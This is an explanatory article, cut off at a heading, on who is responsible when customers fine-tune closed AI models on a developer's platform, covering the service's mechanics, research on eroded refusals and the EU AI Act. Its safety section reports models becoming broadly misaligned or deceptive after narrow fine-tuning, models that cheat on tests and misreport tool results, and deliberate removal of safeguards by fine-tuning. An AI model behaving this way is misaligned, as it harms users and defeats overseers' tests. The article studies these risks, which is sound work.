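# Who is responsible when customers fine-tune closed AI models on the developer's own platform

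## How fine-tuning on a developer's platform works, and who still offers it

Hosted fine-tuning is a service in which the developer of an AI model trains it further on a customer's data, using the developer's own computers, and keeps the retrained model there. Sometimes a cloud company does the hosting with the developer's permission. The customer supplies the examples and uses the retrained model over the internet. Businesses buy the service to get a model that follows their house style, handles their vocabulary, or does one narrow job more cheaply than a general model would. Control is split because the customer decides what the model is trained on, while the developer or its cloud partner holds the model. If the retrained model then hurts someone or breaks a rule, both sides helped make it.

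A large language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, by computing how likely each possible next token is and then picking one. The computation uses billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. The model's habits, such as being polite or refusing to help with a nerve agent, also come from training rather than from rules that engineers type in, and they are stored in the weights along with its knowledge of grammar and geography. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, and can also retrain it until the refusals are gone.

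A closed model is one whose developer does not publish its weights. Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and most of OpenAI's GPT models are closed, so outsiders can use them only through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers.

Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. This changes the model's weights, whereas writing instructions into a prompt changes only the model's input. Google Cloud advises customers to start with prompting and to use fine-tuning for recurring errors. The model before this extra training is called the base model, and the result is a fine-tuned variant.

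A software firm with 10 million tokens of old customer-support conversations, or about 20,000 conversations averaging 500 tokens each, might fine-tune a closed model on them and sell the resulting assistant. Companies have done much the same. In *Advancing Fine-Tuning in Azure AI Foundry*, a post on Microsoft's blog, AliciaFrame (2025) reported that Decagon AI had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for its customer-service agents and got better accuracy and faster replies. The Korean telephone company SK Telecom went further and worked with OpenAI's engineers on a version of GPT-4 for Korean support conversations. According to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024), the model became 33% better at recognizing what callers wanted, and satisfaction scores rose from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5.

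### One job from upload to use

The support firm must first turn its archive into a training file. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, specifies a text file with one example per line, each pairing a user's message with the answer the model should have given. The minimum is ten examples, and OpenAI suggests starting with 50 good ones. The support firm has thousands, so it mainly has to choose among them. It decides whether to keep conversations in which an employee promised a refund against company policy, and whether to remove names and addresses. OpenAI also describes collecting answers from a larger model to train a smaller one, so the answers need not come from people.

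The firm then uploads the file, and the platform returns an identifier for it. Before training starts, the developer checks the file's format and screens its content for prohibited material.

To create the job, the firm names a base model, the file and a training method. It can also adjust a few settings, called hyperparameters: how many times training passes over the file (each pass is an epoch), how many examples the system processes before each adjustment of the weights, and how large the adjustments are. The developer controls the rest of the training code. Training can be quick and cheap. A tiny sample job in OpenAI's guide, with 1,700 training tokens over ten epochs, took about fifteen minutes. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Foundry platform, advertised training from $1.70 per million input tokens in May 2026. At that rate, one pass over the support firm's 10 million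 tokens costs $17, though the better models cost more.

What training produces depends on the technique. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and leaves the host with a changed copy of the whole model. The cheaper way is to freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. In the common form known as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the model's large tables of weights stay as they are, and training learns a correction to some of them:

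W′ = W + BA

Here W is one of the original tables, and B and A are two thin tables whose product has the same shape as W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, roughly 0.4% as many. The host can keep a single copy of the base model running and load each customer's adapter when that customer's request arrives. The adapter doesn't work without the base weights, so a customer who obtained the adapter file still wouldn't have a working model.

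OpenAI saves a usable snapshot, or checkpoint, at the end of each epoch and keeps the last three. If a model begins to memorise its examples and gets worse at new ones, the customer can go back to an earlier checkpoint. To check for this, the customer holds some conversations back from training and compares the variant's answers on them with the base model's. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes a preview feature that automatically evaluates the model after the job. OpenAI has been retiring its own evaluation tools and now directs customers to Promptfoo, a separate testing tool. In all of these tests, customers can only send the variant prompts and read its answers, so they learn only about the behaviours they thought to test.

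When the firm is satisfied with the variant, it puts it into its product by changing one line of code. A finished job at OpenAI produces a model ID that begins with "ft:" and the name of the base model. The firm's software sends that ID with each request, and the developer's servers run the variant and return its answer. The firm never receives the weights, but it can submit the ID as the starting point for another job, so a variant that has been on sale for a year may have been trained on several rounds of data.

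### Training on answers and training on scores

The job above was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. For a customer's message x and an example answer made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T, training adjusts the weights θ to reduce this quantity:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The term p_θ is the probability the model assigns to the next token of the example answer, given the message and the answer so far. If the model assigns the right token a probability of 0.9, the token adds about 0.1 to the sum, while a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Google Cloud similarly describes fine-tuning as shrinking the gap between the model's predictions and the labels in the dataset. The formula doesn't distinguish what the firm meant to teach from other patterns in its files, so if its employees never declined a request, that is one of the patterns the model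 is trained on.

Reinforcement fine-tuning needs no example answers. The customer supplies prompts and a grader, which is a program or another model that scores whatever the model being trained writes. On Google's platform the model produces several candidate answers to each prompt, together with its reasoning, and the grader scores each one between −1 and 1. Training then updates an adapter so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A customer can combine up to 16 graders, each with its own weight, so that training pushes up the average of

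R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)

where rᵢ is the score from one grader and wᵢ is how much it counts. The simplest graders compare the answer with a reference value. Others ask a Gemini model to judge it against a rubric, run the customer's Python code, or send the answer to a program the customer hosts on Google's cloud. Google suggests a few dozen to a few hundred prompts for this method, against hundreds or thousands of examples for the supervised kind. Microsoft recommends it for fields such as mathematics and chemistry, where experts would agree on the right answer and a lucky guess is unlikely.

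The support firm might use a grader to teach refund calculations, with 1 for the correct amount and −1 for a wrong one. It might also score the assistant on whether the user closes the ticket, which would reward a false promise as readily as a real solution. A reviewer reading the training prompts would see only ordinary questions about invoices. In supervised fine-tuning, the customer influences the model through a file that a reviewer can read, but here much of that influence comes through the scoring rule, and the undesirable answers do not exist until the model writes them during training.

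Google and Microsoft also sell preference tuning, which falls between these methods: the customer supplies pairs of answers and marks the better one.

### What each party sees and controls

| Stage | Customer | Developer or cloud host |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Chooses, edits and uploads the examples; knows where they came from | Receives the file, screens it and can reject it |
| Training settings | Picks a base model and method from a menu; sets the number of epochs and a few other values; writes the grader, if there is one | Draws up the menu; writes and runs the training code |
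| Weights | Holds a model ID | Stores the base weights and the adapter or changed copy |
| Tests | Tests the variant on its own task by sending prompts | Can run safety tests on the variant before releasing it to the customer, and can examine the weights |
| Outputs | Writes the instructions, adds filters, sees how people use the product | Runs every request on its servers and can monitor or block use |
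| Shutdown | Can delete the variant or stop calling it | Sets the date on which the base model and all its variants stop working |

The table doesn't show that the parties differ in how well they understand what they see. A developer with thousands of customers can read the support firm's file without knowing that one answer misstates the firm's warranty. The firm knows its warranty but doesn't know how the file may have changed the model's behaviour on subjects its customers never raise.

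A customer that downloads an open-weight model and trains it on its own machines has nearly every power listed in both columns. Nobody else screens the training data or monitors how the model is used, and the original developer cannot switch the model off.

### What customers can still buy in December 2026

OpenAI did more than anyone to make fine-tuning on a developer's platform common, but it is now closing its service. It opened self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and by April 2024 thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* describes three stages of closure. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job. From 2 July, it also turned away those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining active customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January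 2027.

Existing variants keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. Variants of GPT-4.1 nano and of o4-mini, the only model ordinary customers could train with reinforcement learning, were due to shut down on 23 October 2026. OpenAI later set 14 January 2027 as the last day for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their variants. A customer who trains a variant in the first days of January will be able to use it for little more than a week. OpenAI dates its notice for these four models to 14 October 2026, three months ahead. Its stated minimum notice for generally available models is six months, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster shutdown.

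If the support firm built its assistant on GPT-4.1 mini, it has until mid-January to find a replacement. OpenAI recommends the newer GPT-6 Luna. The firm can take its training file to another host, but not the variant.

OpenAI gave no reason for the closure in its schedule, in the note of 8 May 2026 that it added to its 2024 announcement, or in the parts of its email that a customer quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's forum. In another thread there, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one user suspected a shortage of computing power and another wondered whether newer models follow instructions well enough to make the service unnecessary. Tessl, a software company, favoured the second explanation on its blog, and pointed out that OpenAI was still recommending fine-tuning to businesses in 2025. The explanation is plausible,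 but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

Microsoft lets customers fine-tune OpenAI's models for longer than OpenAI does and, in one respect, more widely. Under the schedule Microsoft had published by June 2026, new customers can train variants of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini only until the base models retire in October 2026. Existing customers can train until at least April 2027, and their variants will run until October 2027. Demand seems to be one reason for the longer support. Microsoft's *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) reports that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through variants of those two models. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) also moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 to "gated" general availability, meaning that Microsoft approves each customer. OpenAI never offered self-serve fine-tuning of a GPT-5 model on its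 own platform. How long a variant lasts and which models a customer can alter may therefore depend on a cloud company that did not develop the model.

Google is expanding its fine-tuning service. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* show that supervised fine-tuning became generally available for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite on 19 October 2026, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. Reinforcement fine-tuning became available as a preview in the platform's web console in September. Customers can protect a tuned model with encryption keys they manage, and can copy it between Google Cloud regions, which gives them somewhat more control over where it is stored. Google did not announce fine-tuning for the four Gemini 4 models when it released them in October and November.

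Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers both closed and open-weight models through a service called Bedrock. As of July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed four of Amazon's own closed text models (Nova 2 Lite, Nova Lite, Nova Micro and Nova Pro), some image models, and several versions of Meta's open-weight Llama. The only Anthropic model on the list was Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024 and is several generations old. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed only one closed model, Nova 2 Lite.

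The French developer Mistral has deprecated its self-serve fine-tuning API, which is "no longer actively supported", according to Mistral AI's *Fine-tuning API (legacy)*. The company now promotes Forge, a platform launched in March 2026. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models* reported at the launch that businesses and governments can use Forge to train models more thoroughly than a fine-tuning API allows.

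Apart from GPT-5 at Microsoft, the closed models that a business can still fine-tune are small, old, or a generation behind the developer's best. That limits how much damage a badly trained variant can do today, but it may not hold next year, since Google has been offering fine-tuning for newer Flash models within months of their release.

Customers who want more choice can have a host fine-tune an open-weight model for them. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) announced support for models from the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, from Meta, and from OpenAI, whose gpt-oss-120b has public weights. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes a service where customers choose between an adapter and full fine-tuning for models such as Llama 3.1. Together AI, an independent host,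 sells both kinds too. The steps are the same as those the support firm followed with its closed model. Some hosts would let the firm download the finished weights, while others only run the model on the customer's behalf. Because the base weights are public, withholding the finished weights protects no secret, and a customer that wants the file can always download the base model and do the training itself. Microsoft supports this through what it calls managed compute, where customers supply the virtual machines for training and hosting, but it does not offer OpenAI's models that way.

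## What fine-tuning does to a model's safety behaviour

Fine-tuning can make a model more likely to answer dangerous requests even when the training file contains nothing dangerous. The support firm's 20,000 conversations are about invoices, refunds and lost passwords. Training on them may improve the assistant's answers about refunds but also make it more likely to write malware when asked. The firm would probably not notice the second change, because it tests the assistant on refunds.

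### Why ordinary data can weaken refusals

Near the end of training, developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. They show it examples of these requests paired with refusals, and they reward answers that people or other models have rated as safe. The refusals depend on the same weights as everything else the model does, so there is no separate safety component that a customer's fine-tuning job could leave unchanged.

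The support firm's job adjusts those weights only to make its example answers more likely. Nobody in the file asks for malware, so whether the model still refuses to write it has no bearing on the training. A developer that wanted to protect refusals could add them to the quantity that training reduces:

L_total(θ) = L_customer(θ) + λ · L_refusal(θ)

L_customer is the loss on the firm's conversations, calculated with the formula for supervised fine-tuning. L_refusal is the same loss on dangerous requests paired with refusals, and λ sets the weight on refusals. In a plain fine-tuning job λ is zero, so training will favour a change that fits the support conversations slightly better, however much it weakens the model's refusals.

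In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) suggested two reasons why refusals get worse after fine-tuning. One is that neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The other is that helpfulness and caution conflict, so a training file containing only helpful answers may push the model towards helping with every request.

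*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews later explanations of why fine-tuning weakens safety behaviour. According to one, safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, which usually determine whether the rest is a refusal ("I can't") or not ("Sure"). Fine-tuning on 20,000 answers with compliant openings could therefore undo much of that training. Other researchers think safety behaviour depends on a small share of the model's weights, which a customer's fine-tuning might disturb by accident. Others think models revert towards what they learned from the much larger body of text they saw before any safety training.

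In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada had a small Llama model write its own answers to the questions in two ordinary datasets, then trained it on those answers. The resulting model was much less harmful than one trained on the datasets' original answers, and with one dataset it was even slightly safer after the first epoch than before training. The damage therefore seems to come mainly from new content or formatting in the answers, and much less from the training process itself. This is a problem for the support firm, which is paying for new content and a new format.

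### What ordinary datasets did to refusals

Qi and colleagues published their results about two months after OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fine-tuned that model through OpenAI's API, and fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat themselves. To simulate well-meaning customers, they trained both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of general instructions with helpful answers. They also trained Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, which pairs questions about images with answers. They made one pass over each dataset.

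The researchers then sent each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The rates below are the share of answers that got a 5.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
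| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

(The starting rates for a single model differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions, which the researchers kept the same before and after training.)

After fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fully harmful answers to nearly one request in three, up from about one in 18. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were more likely than others to get harmful answers. With Llama, where the researchers could vary more settings, larger adjustments to the weights and smaller batches of examples generally made the model less safe. Customers of hosted services can now change both settings, and they normally do so to improve accuracy on their own task.

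Qi and colleagues also tried the equivalent of raising λ above zero, by mixing examples of refusals into the Alpaca data. The harmful-response rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8% with 250 of these examples, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. A host could do this for every customer's job with little extra effort, but it left the rate about four times as high as the base model's.

Later studies of open-weight models found the same kind of erosion with narrower data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports it after training on school mathematics problems, film-review sentiment and code. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also found it after mathematics training, though the loss was smaller than with harmful data. The case closest to a real business is in *SafeTune* (2026), which trained a small Llama model on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The model's refusal rate on HarmBench, a standard set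 of harmful requests, dropped from 87.0% to 57.5%. Its score on medical exam questions barely changed, from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a clinic that tested only its medical knowledge would not have noticed the drop in refusals.

Fraser and colleagues also used Alpaca and Dolly. They trained two small open models five times on each dataset, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples). Both models became more harmful on average with either dataset, but the amount varied with the seed. After four epochs on Dolly, one copy of the Llama model complied with 73% of unsafe requests and another with 82%. The increase from 5.5% to 31.8% that Qi and colleagues found is much larger than that spread. Still, a difference of a few percentage points between two variants, or between two safety fixes, means little unless someone has repeated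 the training.

Fine-tuning data can make a model safer or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with their general-purpose base models. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its base, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. Fairly superficial features of a dataset seem to matter. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) found that safety was linked to the length of the prompts, their emotional tone and the variety of their vocabulary. Earlier work cited by Fraser and colleagues found that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats damaged safety most. A filter that looks for prohibited text would not reject a file because of this formatting.

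The result most relevant to hosted fine-tuning is less alarming. Fraser and colleagues also trained GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly, this time on OpenAI's own platform, and the model became less harmful than its base. The training log recorded a safety evaluation. The researchers concluded that OpenAI had added protections, but couldn't tell from outside whether these applied during training or when the fine-tuned model answers requests. The test covered one small model on one host, so it doesn't establish that Google's or Amazon's services would do as well. The result is also a good reason not to treat the 2023 rates for GPT-3.5 Turbo as current.

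### Broad effects from narrow training

The studies above tested how models respond to harmful requests. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning could also make GPT-4o give malicious answers to harmless questions. They trained it through OpenAI's API on programming requests answered with insecure code. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

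The dataset held 6,000 examples, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study from OpenAI (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). Betley's team also built two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Since the same insecure code did not have this effect when users had asked for it, the researchers suggested that the misalignment came from what the answers implied about the assistant's intentions.

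The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the 20% figure comes from eight questions that the original researchers picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions they had registered in advance, the rate was 6%. Eight questions are also too few to compare models with much confidence.

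A test for weakened refusals can miss this problem. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in an open model from Alibaba, but the model's responses to a standard set of harmful requests showed no strong sign of misalignment. A host that tests fine-tuned models only with harmful requests, such as requests for bomb recipes, may therefore approve a model that answers "I feel bored" with dangerous suggestions.

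#### OpenAI's account of the cause

Wang and colleagues reproduced the effect and found that it also occurs with training data unrelated to code. They had GPT-4o write questions on health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects, with correct and incorrect answers, and trained models on each set. Incorrect advice on any of the subjects produced broad misalignment. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, and they are also harder for a reviewer to spot.

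To find out why, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the numbers inside a running model into millions of features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They ran the same prompts through GPT-4o before and after training and ranked the features by how much more active they had become. They then turned each of the top 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, up or down and observed what the model wrote. Ten features strongly affected misaligned behaviour. The strongest normally responds to the speech of morally dubious characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the ordinary GPT-4o produce malicious responses, and turning it down suppressed the behaviour in misaligned variants.

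Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a model learns to imitate many sorts of character from the text it sees in its first stage of training. One way to make insecure code more likely is to strengthen a character who would write it, and that character has other habits too. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found a similar pattern in other models, where bad training data strengthened features for manipulation, sarcasm, role-play and attempts to get round a model's restrictions. Experiments in which researchers turned features up and down show that this is more than a correlation, although Wang and colleagues say they only partly understand how particular features lead to particular behaviours.

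The effect also appeared in reinforcement fine-tuning, when a grader rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers. A milder version appeared in models that had learned to cheat on programming tests. They scored 0% on the main misalignment test but became more deceptive in other ways, such as confidently reporting results from tools they could not use. The support firm would run a similar risk if it rewarded the assistant for closing tickets.

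Real business data may be less hazardous than these experiments suggest. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on flawed material written by people, including vulnerable code and bad answers to mathematics questions, the misaligned answers came mainly from variants that had also become incoherent. Among the other variants, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. An archive of support conversations with the usual human mistakes looks more like this material than like 6,000 deliberately wrong answers.

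#### How well the effect holds up, and whether it can be reversed

Schreiber and Goldstein carried out the largest replication. They confirmed the result on GPT-4o and fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, training each one twice. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became broadly misaligned both times, and three others did so once. Larger models were more susceptible (r = 0.67). But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which compared eight open models on 13 datasets, found no clear relationship with size, so customers can't assume that a small model is immune. The same study found that the overall rate of misalignment depends on the judge, the cut-off and the prompts, and that a low rate can hide a large change in one behaviour. Among the behaviours measured, deception rose most consistently.

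Schreiber and Goldstein also argue that the problem is avoidable. In their tests the models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 of a 40-step, single-epoch run, before any significant misalignment appeared. But OpenAI's platform saves snapshots only at the end of an epoch, so a customer fine-tuning there could not go back to step 8 of such a run. For GPT-4o the researchers instead cut the size of the weight adjustments to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

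Their remedy did not work when they trained the 12 models on reckless medical advice. All of them became misaligned, and none could avoid this while keeping 90% of the task performance. This was partly because the test questions overlapped with the training subject. A customer that doesn't know its archive contains bad advice also has no reason to slow the training down.

Wang and colleagues reversed the effect in a misaligned GPT-4o by training it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, after which almost no misaligned answers remained. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. Rao and colleagues saw an equally fast recovery in their Alibaba model, which also seemed to resist further attempts to misalign it, but the good answers in their training data were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the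 model could be misaligned again. This finding comes from one model, trained mainly on financial advice, and doesn't overturn the GPT-4o result, but it means that a recovery may depend on something as trivial as answer length.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found a more serious difficulty, which is that the usual test questions can miss misalignment caused by fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's API on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual questions, GPT-4o's misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But when the same questions included an instruction to put the answer in a programming template, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the mixture.

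Retraining a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 good conversations worked much better, but the model still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time in the programming template, about ten times the rate without the template. One of the original controls, training on insecure code "for teaching", could also produce misalignment. GPT-4.1 trained this way gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions had a similar classroom framing, though GPT-4o hardly ever did.

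A host's standard safety test uses general questions, on which these variants behave well. The customer's users write the kind of messages that the training file contained, so they are more likely to meet the bad behaviour, and the customer is the one who could write realistic tests for it. The host, however, can check the model's internals, which the customer of a closed model cannot access. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature was already more active when 5% of the training data was bad, while their question-and-answer tests still detected no problem.

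### Refusal rates and real harm

A harmful-response rate measures what a model will write when researchers ask for something bad. Fraser and colleagues showed that this can be only loosely related to harm. They asked two fine-tuned models for insults to use on a relative. One wrote a vague sentence about the economy and the other wrote a list of abuse. Both answers counted as compliance on the benchmark, but they scored 0.04 and 0.90 on a separate toxicity scale from 0 to 1. Qi and colleagues likewise acknowledge that they graded inappropriate content without measuring how realistic or large the resulting harm would be.

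The risk also depends on the product around the model. An assistant that filters its answers and is open only to logged-in customers gives a would-be malware author less help than the raw variant does. A variant that refuses every harmful request can still misstate a warranty to thousands of people, and none of these benchmarks would detect that.

The studies discussed here show in laboratory tests that fine-tuning can change a model's safety behaviour. No customer relied on the models' answers in these tests. None of the studies traces an injury, financial loss or public incident to a hosted fine-tuned model, or estimates how often such changes have hurt anyone.

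An outsider would also find it difficult to trace an incident to fine-tuning. The public sees the name of the support firm's product, but only the firm and the host know which variant it used and what was in the training file. Base models give bad answers too, so an investigator would have to ask the base model and the variant the same questions many times to see whether training had made the difference. Nobody outside the host can do that once the variant and its base model have been retired, as OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 soon will be.

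### Whether a fine-tunable closed model is as risky as an open one

Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), by Qi and the same co-authors, argues that a closed model which customers can fine-tune is much closer in risk to an open model than people might expect from its closed weights. On this view, policymakers should pay less attention to whether a model is open or closed and more to how people use it.

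The brief has good evidence that keeping a model's weights secret does not by itself preserve its refusals. In the 2023 tests, fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset raised the closed model's harmful-response rate by 26 percentage points and the open model's by 16. Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, have since deliberately used hosted fine-tuning to remove the safeguards of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, as its newsletter *AI Safety* (2025) reports.

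Risk also depends on what happens after training, which differs between open and closed models. Anyone who has downloaded an open model can run a damaged version in private for as long as they like. The host of a closed model can log each request to a customer's fine-tuned variant, block an answer before it reaches the user, compare the variant with thousands of others, and switch it off.

While Fraser and colleagues were testing GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI emailed to say that it had flagged their account for producing political campaign material. Ten questions in the safety benchmark almost certainly triggered the flag. The researchers could not resolve the matter before their deadline, so they dropped those questions and continued testing. OpenAI was evidently monitoring the account's outputs, which nobody does for a Llama model on a private server. But the warning went to people who were checking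 whether a variant was safe, and a customer that receives one may decide to test less.

These powers do little if the host doesn't use them or doesn't know what to look for. A filter for hate speech won't catch a wrong refund policy, and a shutdown comes only after somebody has noticed the problem. The powers probably help most with well-meaning customers, who have nothing to hide and would want to know that their variant had stopped refusing harmful requests. The brief was right that fine-tuning can undo a closed model's safety training, but it went too far in treating the overall risk as nearly the same. The difference depends on how closely the host watches its variants.

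Customers who fine-tune a closed model can't repair its safety behaviour by editing the weights themselves, as users of an open model can. *SafeTune* partly repaired its medical model by blending the weights with those of the original, layer by layer, which took less than five seconds and left medical accuracy almost unchanged. The repair needs testing, because a cruder attempt at full strength cut refusals to 13.5% and ruined medical accuracy as well. A hospital that has fine-tuned Llama can try this itself, whereas one that has fine-tuned Gemini has to ask Google.

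## Who counts as the provider under the EU AI Act

When a customer fine-tunes a closed model on the developer's platform, the developer probably remains responsible for the result under the EU AI Act. No article of the Act settles this, so the answer depends on the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), particularly a footnote about who controls a model's weights.

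The Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions about the Act, these rules apply only to providers. Providers must, for example, document their models, and providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. If the support firm's variant has no provider, nobody has these duties for what the fine-tuning changed.

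The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems, which combine a model with other components, such as a chat window. The support firm sells its assistant under its own name, so it is the provider of that system, regardless of who trained the model. The provider of the model is much less obvious.

### The definition and what it leaves open

Under Article 3(3), a provider is a person or organisation that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, even if the model is free of charge. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time in the course of business. Offering access through an API is enough, wherever the company has its headquarters.

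Google developed Gemini and sells access to it under that name, so Google is the provider of Gemini. A customer's fine-tuned variant is harder to classify. Google may have developed the variant, since it ran the training, or the customer may have had it developed, since the customer chose the training examples and paid Google to train on them. An example in the guidelines seems to fit the second description. If company A has company B develop a model on its behalf, and A places the model on the market, then A is the provider.

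That example helps only if the variant is a model in its own right. Recital 97 of the Act says that models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". Recitals, the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, help courts interpret it but create no duties. Neither Recital 97 nor the Act's articles explain how much fine-tuning makes a new model or who then becomes its provider. Article 25 has rules on when responsibility passes to a company that modifies someone else's product, but they cover high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and not general-purpose models.

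The Commission does not count a model as general-purpose if it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, even if its training took an enormous amount of computation. This exclusion wouldn't cover the support firm's variant, even though the firm's product only answers questions about invoices, because a language model fine-tuned on 20,000 support conversations can still write code and summarise contracts.

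### Who is the modifier?

The Commission's guidelines use the term "downstream modifier" for an actor that modifies a general-purpose model, is distinct from the original provider and does not act on the provider's behalf. When a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's platform, it isn't obvious which of them is the modifier. According to a footnote in the guidelines, which gives fine-tuning via an API as its example, regulators must decide this case by case, and an important factor "may be who has the control over the model's weights".

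Customers of hosted fine-tuning never control the weights, so the footnote suggests that the developer is the modifier. But the Commission says only that control over the weights "may" be important, names no other factors, and doesn't work through the example.

| | Fine-tuning uses up to a third of the original training computation | Fine-tuning uses more than a third |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is the modifier | Still the same model; the developer remains its provider | Still the same model; the developer remains its provider |
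| Customer is the modifier | The customer normally does not become a model provider; no rule states who answers for the change | The customer normally becomes the provider of the modified model |

#### If the developer modifies the model

The Commission treats a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run, the long first stage that gives the model its general abilities. Any later development by the provider, or on the provider's behalf, belongs to the same model, whether it happens before or after release. Under this rule, the support firm's variant would legally be the same model as its base, however much computation the fine-tuning used. An earlier draft, from April 2025, would have treated a provider's own larger modifications as distinct models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*.

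The Commission chose the broad rule because developers change their models all the time and nobody has found a good boundary between a new version and a new model. For now, it counts every version that one provider derives from one large pre-training run as a single model. This makes sense for a developer's own updates but is odder for hosted fine-tuning, because the hundreds of thousands of variants that OpenAI's customers trained would legally be a handful of models, however differently they respond to dangerous requests.

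The rule also affects deadlines. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. GPT-4.1 mini came out in April 2025, so a variant that the support firm trained in 2026 would have the same 2027 deadline. OpenAI will have removed the model and all its variants from its platform by then.

#### If the customer modifies the model

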